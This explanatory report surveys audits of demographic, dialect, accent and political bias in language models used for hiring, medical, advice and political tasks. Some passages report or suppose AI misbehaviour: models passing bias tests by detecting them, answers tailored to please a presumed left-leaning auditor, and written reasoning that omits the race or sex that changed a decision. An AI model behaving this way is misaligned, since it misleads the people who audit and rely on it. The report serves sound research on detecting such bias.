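The largest study that used scores instead of yes/no answers reached a different result for GPT-3.5. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had the model score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with White men of similar background, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

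GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 can mean that a few applicants moved by five points. About 35% of applicants reached a pass mark of 80. Compared with White men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to reach it, White women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely.

Averaging over both sexes can hide a racial gap. In the same data, Black applicants as a whole scored 0.07 points below White ones, because the penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out. Gao and colleagues report race gaps only for men and women together, so some of their small gaps could hide larger ones that run in opposite directions for men and women.

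GPT-3.5 favored women in one study and men in the other, possibly because the studies used different cutoffs. When a model accepts 91% of applicants, a name can change the outcome only for the weakest, whereas with a pass mark of 80 it can change the outcome for applicants near the top third. The model could treat women better in one range and worse in the other. The two studies also used different résumés and prompts, and neither isolates the cause.

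Models more often favor men when asked about pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 120 real résumés under male, female or neutral names, with pronouns after the neutral ones. They asked separately whether to hire the applicant, how qualified the applicant was and what pay to offer. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested seven old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2). Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they usually rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven offered women less on average, by under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. The widest gap was 11 cents, from Mistral on consulting jobs when the prompt told it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion.

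Keita and colleagues found a pay gap in the same direction and then looked for its source. They turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimate a salary. The prompt described the model either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. The men's versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But besides different names and pronouns, the men's résumés had words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic".

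To separate the two effects, the researchers swapped names and wording independently on 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of four models in the recruiter role, but raised it in only one model in the expert role. The masculine wording raised it in every case. The name had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates in either role, so its pay gap appears to come from the adjectives. Gao and colleagues had found that the same model favored women by 1.85 points when deciding whom to interview. Both results can be right, because a model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and employers on average pay women less.

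OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 before this follow-up, so nobody can find out how much of the model's pay gap came from the name. The study's racial comparisons are harder to use. They varied widely between models, and when Keita and colleagues checked whether models recognized the intended groups, the models identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time.

### The employer's own words

In most of these tests, the job posting stays the same or hardly matters, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied it in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers, both at the Japanese company Recruit, tested six small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate whose sex or race the prompt stated explicitly. Each average below is based on 120 ratings.

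Women's average rating fell from 7.53 for ads with cooperative language to 6.72 for ads with competitive language. Men's fell from 7.11 to 6.85, a change that was not statistically significant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women, but the competitive wording mostly removed an advantage, since women scored 0.42 above men for the cooperative ads and only 0.13 below them for the competitive ads.

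The results on race also need careful interpretation. The researchers compared job ads that stressed equal opportunity with ads that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity ad | "Cultural fit" ad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

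The "cultural fit" ads lowered the average rating of Black candidates more than twice as much as that of White candidates, but White candidates still had the lowest average under both kinds of ad. The gap between groups was larger under the equal-opportunity ads, where White candidates trailed by more than a point. Some of those ads said that candidates from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, and a model might reasonably take that into account when rating how well the job suits a Black candidate. The models were also very small, and stating a candidate's race is a much blunter cue than a name.

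An employer's text also affects the decisions of larger commercial models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a plain screening task with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap by race or gender. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text and a yes/no answer, all three models favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap vanished when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the models tested, including open-weight ones, the gap reached 15 points under some combinations of context and anti-discrimination instruction. Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black and female applicants.

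None of this appeared in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful case for explaining the disagreement because Gao and colleagues tested it too. They found a gap of 0.4 points, and their prompt also included the employer's name and location. The model's age can't explain the difference here. The remaining possible explanations are the résumés, the text about company culture, and the instruction not to discriminate, which Gao and colleagues didn't use. Asking for the top 10% may also matter, because a stricter standard changes which applicants are borderline.

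Names alone can still produce gaps in some recent models' scores. Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups. They found 29 significant differences between groups in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. In a separate test with Indian surnames, none of the four models showed an overall difference by caste. Some individual pairs of surnames did get very different scores. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave one résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. But the researchers picked these pairs out afterwards and found gaps in both directions, so an employer who tested only one pair could be misled.

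### Overcorrection

Several of these researchers suspect overcorrection, in which training meant to remove a bias against a group leaves the model biased in that group's favor. An and colleagues name it as one likely cause of their results, Gerszberg and colleagues raise it as speculation, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi use the term for the low ratings of White candidates under equal-opportunity ads. Overcorrection would explain why gaps in favor of women and Black applicants appear in models from so many developers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites two more studies that found bias against men. David Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, and in the JobFair benchmark seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

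There is much less evidence outside hiring. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported favoritism towards women and minorities in written scenarios that included credit decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models on lending and found no gap that remained statistically significant after correction.

Overcorrection doesn't explain everything, since the lower scores for Black men in An and colleagues' study and the salary gaps look like ordinary stereotyping. Training also isn't the only possible cause of the gaps that favor minorities. Karvonen and Marks instructed the models not to discriminate, which might itself push a model in that direction. The instruction can't be enough on its own, because the plain version of the task included it and produced almost no gap. The diversity language in Meta's text was another possible cause, but the gap remained after the researchers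 deleted it.

Overcorrection describes many of the results well and is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet shown that it is the cause. A direct test would compare a model before and after the training that shapes its answers, and none of these hiring studies did that.

### Bias removed, or the test learned

OpenAI could have produced GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gap by making the model less inclined to use race and sex when judging people, or by training it on résumés with swapped names until it passed this kind of test. The difference matters to employers because a model that had only learned the test might treat real applicants unequally when something other than their names signals race.

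Developers know these tests. The names Bertrand and Mullainathan used have been public for over twenty years, and Tamkin and colleagues wrote their scenarios while working for a developer. Developers could therefore have trained their models on the tests, but this isn't evidence that any developer did.

Karvonen and Marks found no gap on the plain task but a large one once the prompt looked more like real use. Narrow training would be expected to produce this pattern, but a sincere, general effort that worked imperfectly could also produce it. Models can also behave well because they detect an obvious test, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did when given identical candidates side by side. This explanation is less likely for Gao and colleagues' results, since their models received one applicant at a time, with no other applicant for comparison.

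An outside auditor can make the narrow explanation less likely by using new names, indirect cues and the employer's real prompt. Karvonen and Marks used colleges as an indirect cue, adding an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown, to anonymized résumés. Open-weight models favored the applicants from the historically Black universities. A model that showed no gap on many unfamiliar tests like this would probably also treat most real applicants evenly. To determine what the developer did, an auditor would still need the training data and the versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, which only the developer has for a closed model.

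### From a bare model to a hiring product

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes how hiring software can rank applicants. A language model is used only to sort the résumé and the job description into standard fields. An embedding model then turns each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software ranks the applicants by how closely their numbers match the job's. This design is more typical than pasting résumés into a bare model and asking for a yes or no, which employers mostly don't do.

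The embedding step can also be biased. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models in a simulated search for candidates. According to the University of Washington, the three models favored White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favored Black men's names over White men's. Results for recent chat models are nearly the opposite, so a product whose chat model passes every name test could still rank Black applicants lower.

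Other parts of a product can shrink or widen a gap. Software that deletes names before the model sees them removes the cue that most audits test, but leaves colleges and clubs in place. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes/no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer who switched models but kept the old cutoff would change who gets through. They conclude that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, rules and permissions, and not of the model alone.

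Having a person review an AI's recommendations doesn't reliably correct its bias. In another University of Washington study, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias when working alone, but when a simulated AI made biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias.

A test on a bare model is still useful to a company deciding which model to build on, and a large gap is a good reason to look closely at any product that uses the model. But whether or not the test finds a gap, it is weak evidence about how the product itself treats people. That matters in disputes such as the one over Workday's screening software. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. To test such a product, an auditor has to send matched applications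 through it, with the employer's own job ads and cutoff, and record who reaches the recruiter's shortlist.

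## Testing for dialect, accent and unequal advice

Screening software that deletes an applicant's name still passes on their writing, and a recorded interview also reveals their accent. People who ask a chatbot for advice also reveal a lot about themselves, mostly unintentionally. A name test can't show how a model reacts to these cues, and the training that makes models careful about stated race may not extend to grammar or pronunciation.

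### The same message in another dialect

Most later work builds on an experiment that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in August 2024. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. They replaced the recordings with short texts in standard American English and in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, for example, "she be working late" means that she usually works late. Using prompts that never mentioned race, the researchers asked language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to describe the writer of each text, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to different adjectives.

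The models favored words such as "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" to describe writers of African American English, according to Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the same models used "brilliant", "ambitious" and "intelligent".

The difference also appeared in the models' decisions. They matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of AAE writers and 62.1% of standard English writers. In a murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of standard English writers. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict the outcomes of real trials, because no court decides cases this way.

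Larger models understood African American English (AAE) better and expressed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training on human feedback also widened the gap between what models said about Black people and how they judged AAE. A developer could therefore improve a model's results on tests that mention race explicitly without changing how it responds to dialect.

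Comparing AAE with standard English can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to low prestige, since AAE signals both. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie University, 2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to separate the two. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties: standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black speaker, but the standard one has more prestige. A model that gives lower scores only to Pidgin is more likely reacting to prestige, while one that gives lower scores to both is more likely reacting to race or foreignness. Ten open-weight models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate, producing more than half a million scores. The models associated different varieties with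 different stereotypes.

The researchers chose housing because people also discriminate by voice there. Abdullah explains to Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that landlords in US telephone experiments offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income.

Orji says any difference in the scores must come from the dialect, because the meaning stays the same. That rules out meaning as the cause, but written Pidgin is also rarer, and a model may associate it with casual writing. An auditor could add a fifth version, in sloppy standard English, to measure how much of the effect comes from informality.

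Abdullah also argues that ordinary output testing will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words, not in the finished text. An auditor who reads only a few conversations would miss it, since the model will rarely call anyone shady. But an auditor can approximate the probabilities, even for a closed model, by making it choose between "reliable" and "irresponsible" a few hundred times and counting how often it gives each answer. This takes far more requests than reading the probabilities directly.

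*AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) reports similar bias in a newer closed model, GPT-5. It, Llama and every other model in the study rated speakers of German dialects below speakers of standard German. Here, the models were harsher when the prompt said that someone spoke a dialect than when it only showed them the dialect. Developers have presumably trained models to avoid insulting racial groups but not dialect speakers. Carolin Holtermann, a lead author, told the German broadcaster DW that models may pick up what other people write online about dialect speakers, and that developers could train the bias out.

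Dialect doesn't always change a model's answer. An earlier study of where models suggest living or studying found no significant difference between their suggestions for prompts in AAE and in standard English. Asking a model to judge a writer's character probably brings out more bias than asking it to recommend a university.

### Accents in speech models

Some models now process audio directly, and companies use them to score interviews and speaking tests. Unequal accuracy in transcription software is an older problem. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) notes that major systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for White ones. An auditor can measure this gap by comparing transcripts with what people said.

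A model can also transcribe a speaker accurately and still give a lower score. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a 2026 conference paper by researchers led by the University of Washington, tested how four speech models rated job interviews, presentations and language tests on a seven-point scale. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and the open-weight Qwen 3 Omni, and the accents were American, British, Indian, Chinese and Nigerian. All four models rated American and British accents highest and Chinese and Nigerian accents lowest, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分*). To explain the low scores, the models' comments often falsely described the Chinese and Nigerian speakers as unclear or hard to understand, even though the models had transcribed their speeches accurately.

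Other tests suggest that the effect of an accent depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far models' open-ended answers shifted between accents, regardless of whom the shift favored. On a set of recordings from 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. The models ranked in much the same order from most to least affected on a different set of recordings (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to the particular voices used.

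*The Voice Behind the Words (2026)* compared three speech models' replies to speakers with six accents. The replies were equally respectful in 88% of pairs, so the differences were in helpfulness. LFM2-Audio's replies scored 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for Eastern European accents, which it served worst, than for Southern British accents, which it served best. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.14 points. When another model picked the worst reply in each of 238 groups, it picked the reply to the Eastern European speaker 52 times and the reply to the Chinese speaker 45 times. Chance would give about 40 each, and the differences were not statistically significant.

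Accent seems to matter even less when questions have a fixed right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine audio models and found them fairly robust to the speaker's accent and sex. With the answer options in a fixed order, one model's accuracy varied by no more than 1.75 points across six combinations of accent (American, British or Indian) and sex. Changing the order moved its accuracy by 1 to 5 points. An employer would have less reason to worry about bias when using such a model only to check facts than when asking it how confident a candidate sounded.

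### A whole conversation as the cue

A chatbot often sees much more of a user's writing than one sentence. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's age, sex, ethnicity and other traits. They added a fixed question to the end of each conversation, as if the same person had asked it. Two open-weight models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), answered questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. A doctor had checked that the answers to the medical questions shouldn't depend on who was asking.

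In some of these areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, although sex did not affect eligibility. They were more likely to advise most groups of non-White users to see a doctor, and less likely to advise older users to do so. Both suggested lower salaries to non-White users, though the largest difference was just over $400.

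The "more than half" figure makes the bias sound larger than it was on average. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, and the researchers had picked the medical and legal questions that the models were least sure about. The average shifts by sex and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or smaller in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%, which most users would never notice. Larger shifts on single questions may have cancelled out in these averages.

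The title also overstates what the design can show. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, many were about values or controversial topics, and some users may have said who they were. Nearly all the Black users in the dataset came from Africa, so an auditor can learn little about AAE from their results. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate these cues. To isolate the effect of language, an auditor could write the same conversation in two dialects and ask the model the same question after each version.

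The cause of unequal answers matters less for factual questions, though, because whether someone qualifies for a benefit under the stated rules doesn't depend on their dialect or on what they talked about earlier.

### Medical advice

Doctors have treated patients' pain unequally. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Their own audit covered 17 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No differences between patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study, but six did when the correction was applied within each model. All six favored Black patients over a White man. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points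 more often than the White man.

In their pilot study, the researchers first included the patient's own pain score in the case descriptions, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. A copied number can't reveal bias, so the researchers removed the scores. Otherwise, they would have reported a meaningless finding of perfect equality.

Other medical audits report much larger effects. Young and Matthews describe emergency triage tests in which five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers when the patient's gender was swapped. These flip rates include random variation. Another study they cite, FairMedQA, found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups in twelve models, which are harder to attribute to chance.

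In the largest study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions, one with no social information and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or rich. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the physicians' baseline. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

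These results don't necessarily contradict the null result on pain. The two studies tested different models and asked for different decisions, and the *Nature Medicine* study covered many traits besides race and sex. A further triage audit, which compared models' decisions with what happened to the patients, found harmful changes when the record mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use, but none for race, language or insurance. This is consistent with developers having reduced the effect of stated race on models' decisions more than the effect of poverty or mental illness, but the evidence is still thin. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model that shows no racial bias in testing will also treat homeless patients fairly.

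### Blame in personal disputes

People also ask chatbots to judge whether something they did was wrong. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a test built from 1,298 such situations. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, spends the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. Each situation has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave free-form replies, and Gemini 3 Pro scored all of them.

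In disputes between partners, all ten models were harsher on men. GPT-5.4 put the full blame on the narrator 90.2% of the time when the narrator was a man and 67.9% when the narrator was a woman. The gap averaged 23 percentage points and ranged from 7.5 for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for ByteDance's Doubao. Replies to women also contained more sympathy and more possible reasons for their behavior.

Reading this as bias against male narrators has two problems. Gemini 3 Pro could often tell the narrator's sex from a reply that mentioned "your girlfriend", so any bias of its own could have affected the scores. Also, each narrator in these disputes had wronged a partner of the opposite sex, so the partner's sex changed along with the narrator's. In the benchmark's public disputes, such as those at work, only the narrator's sex changed, and the gap in full blame was about 6 points. But the public disputes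 were also about different things, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger gap came from the partner's sex.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post in all four combinations of the narrator's and the other person's sex. Four models then gave a verdict. In the table, odds below 1 mean the narrator is blamed less when the person in question is a woman than when that person is a man, and odds above 1 mean the narrator is blamed more.

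| Model | Verdicts that changed | Share of changes favoring women | Net shift, points | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 | 0.91 | 2.7 |

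The models were somewhat easier on women who described their own behavior, and much harder on anyone who had wronged a woman. The second effect may account for much of the large gap in GAMA-Bench's disputes between partners.

The odds exaggerate how often a person's sex affects the verdict, because most posts described conduct that was clearly acceptable or clearly not, and those verdicts stayed the same whoever was involved. The direction of the changes is more convincing evidence of bias. GPT-5 mini's changes favored women 3,502 times and men 1,326 times, while random variation would have split them evenly. The number of changes isn't good evidence, because the model's verdicts also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. In a check on 150 posts, repeated runs of the same GPT-5 mini prompt matched the majority verdict 90% to 93% of the time. This implies that two identical runs would disagree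 in at least 10% of cases, about as often as when a person's sex changed.

### Telling a justified difference from an unjustified one

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models answered emails to a university library. The emails asked for articles on a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name or a city's population, and the sender's name suggested one of twelve combinations of sex and ethnicity. The researchers searched the replies for words that revealed the recipient's group. They found no such differences by ethnicity, and only a slight one by sex, in one model. In a similar test in 2006, human librarians sent less complete and less courteous replies to people with African American or Arab-sounding names.

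The models did adjust their formality and vocabulary to the sender's stated role, writing differently to a professor than to a student, as a librarian might. Wang, Bradley and colleagues count this as good professional practice, which seems right as long as both get the same information. But their method compares choice of words, so it could miss a friendly, well-phrased reply that leaves out a useful article. An auditor should therefore score a reply's accuracy, the options it mentions and the action it recommends separately from its wording and tone. A check on tone alone would pass the speech models that were equally polite to everyone but less helpful to some.

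When testing the substance of the advice, the auditor should decide beforehand, for each case, whether the trait ought to change the answer, and ask someone who knows the field, as the Oxford team did with its medical questions. GAMA-Bench includes mild violence between partners, where someone could argue that a man's behavior is on average more dangerous and deserves a sterner warning. That argument doesn't apply to the money for the bees' sugar, so averaging over both kinds of case mixes a debatable difference with an indefensible one.

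The auditor also needs a reference answer for each case, because comparing two groups can't show which one got the worse advice. If non-White users get advice to see a doctor more often than White users, their extra visits may be unnecessary, or White users may be missing care they need. Because physicians had judged the same cases, Omar and colleagues could say that some patients got too many mental health referrals.

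Whether a model should tailor its answer also depends on how it learned of the trait. If a patient says she is pregnant, the advice should take account of it. But a model that infers someone's sex or ethnicity from their grammar will often be wrong, so tailoring the answer can be a fault even when the same answer would be right for a patient who had stated her sex. Where the trait does affect the answer, the model can ask about it or give the advice for each case.

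Finally, the task may make a trait relevant. A speaking test can reasonably take marks off for pronunciation that listeners struggle to follow, but an accounting job interview mostly can't. Even in a speaking test, calling a speaker unintelligible isn't justified if the model has transcribed every word.

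## Testing for political slant

Political questions often have no answer that both sides accept as correct, so auditors give models political questionnaires, have people or other models rate free-form answers, compare responses to requests from opposite sides, and count refusals. Most tests of American models find that they lean left, but the size of the lean depends on the method and on what the prompt reveals about the user.

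### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements, then places them on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Auditors can also give a model questions from an opinion poll and check whether its answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used both methods on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six scored left of center on the Political Compass. On 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 most partisan questions, the figure was 75% to 82%.

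The Political Compass is a crude test. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left, so anyone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score too far right. That flaw can't explain a left-wing score, and correcting it would move the models further left. A score near the center is also ambiguous, since a model that answered at random would get one.

A bigger problem is that few people ask a chatbot to choose from four set answers. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers gave one model 84 open-ended sentence beginnings, and it completed every one with a balanced range of views. They argue that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer.

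The answers also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel put one sentence before each of 500 partisan Pew questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93%. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker of a question without such a sentence, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted 75% of the time that this person would want the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how much a model tailors its answers to an auditor it presumes to be left-leaning.

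Their experiment leaves little doubt that a stated identity can reverse the result. The evidence that models lean left to please academics is weaker. On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also described the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree. This moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as "conservative Republican" did, so most of the lean remained when the asker was described as someone other than an academic. The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel think this can't be the whole explanation, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. But models that all imitated the same conservative would show that pattern too, since those starting further left would have to move further.

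An auditor who uses a questionnaire should therefore repeat it with several kinds of asker and report the results separately for each kind of asker and each issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models all leaned the same way on only 8 of 24 issues. Changing the language of the prompt shifted their positions more than any other change the researchers tried.

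### Ratings from both sides

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided forced choices by asking 10,007 Americans to judge anonymous written answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 evaluations. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning.

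This result is convincing because Republicans and Democrats agreed. Republicans might call an answer slanted merely because they dislike it, but Democrats had no such reason to see a slant towards their own side. The models also wrote their answers freely, so forced-choice questions can't be the only source of the left lean. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

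Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people whether they approved of an answer rather than which way it leaned. They took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and generated 1,600 answers. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer per issue.

The researchers define a neutral answer in two steps. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Among the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap

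|s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the average approval from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is necessary because an answer that annoys everyone equally also has a gap of zero.

The table shows average approval over the 20 issues. A negative gap means that the liberal side liked the answers more. (Some gaps differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

| Answers | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
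|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

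General distrust of AI among conservatives doesn't explain the gaps, because conservatives approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did. Grok's gap is as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides liked its answers less. Its average also combines gaps in opposite directions that offset each other. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and universal basic income more than conservatives did, while conservatives liked its answers on deportation and transgender athletes more.

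On average, people's approval was less than 10 points out of 100 lower for the balanced answers than for answers that took their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues. It was 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 points for liberals on moving money away from the police. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to people objecting to any mention of the other side.

Hiring thousands of human raters is expensive, so auditors often have another model do the scoring, but that model may also be slanted. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles and found that the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A model with this slant could score a balanced answer as left-leaning, so an auditor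 should first compare its scores with those of people on both the left and the right.

### Requests from opposite sides

Paired requests test whether a model helps both sides equally. For example, an auditor might ask for a short speech for stricter gun laws, then one against them. A rater would score each speech out of 10.

| | Speech for | Speech against |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the user asked (0 to 4) | 4 | 4 |
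| Distinct arguments (1 point each, up to 4) | 4 | 3 |
| No caveats that the user didn't ask for (0 or 2) | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** |

The score for this pair is 10 − 7 = 3 points in favor of the left. The auditor runs both requests five times and gets averages of 9.6 and 7.6, a gap of 2.0. After doing the same for 100 issues, the auditor finds that the model helps the left slightly more, by an average of 0.6 points out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5 between issues. The standard error is 2.5/√100 = 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1.

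Raters may find more merit in arguments they agree with, so the auditor needs equal numbers of raters from each side. One side may also have better arguments on a particular issue, which is a reason to test many issues. The test covers only requests to argue a case, so a model that writes equally good speeches for both sides could still lean left when someone asks it an open question.

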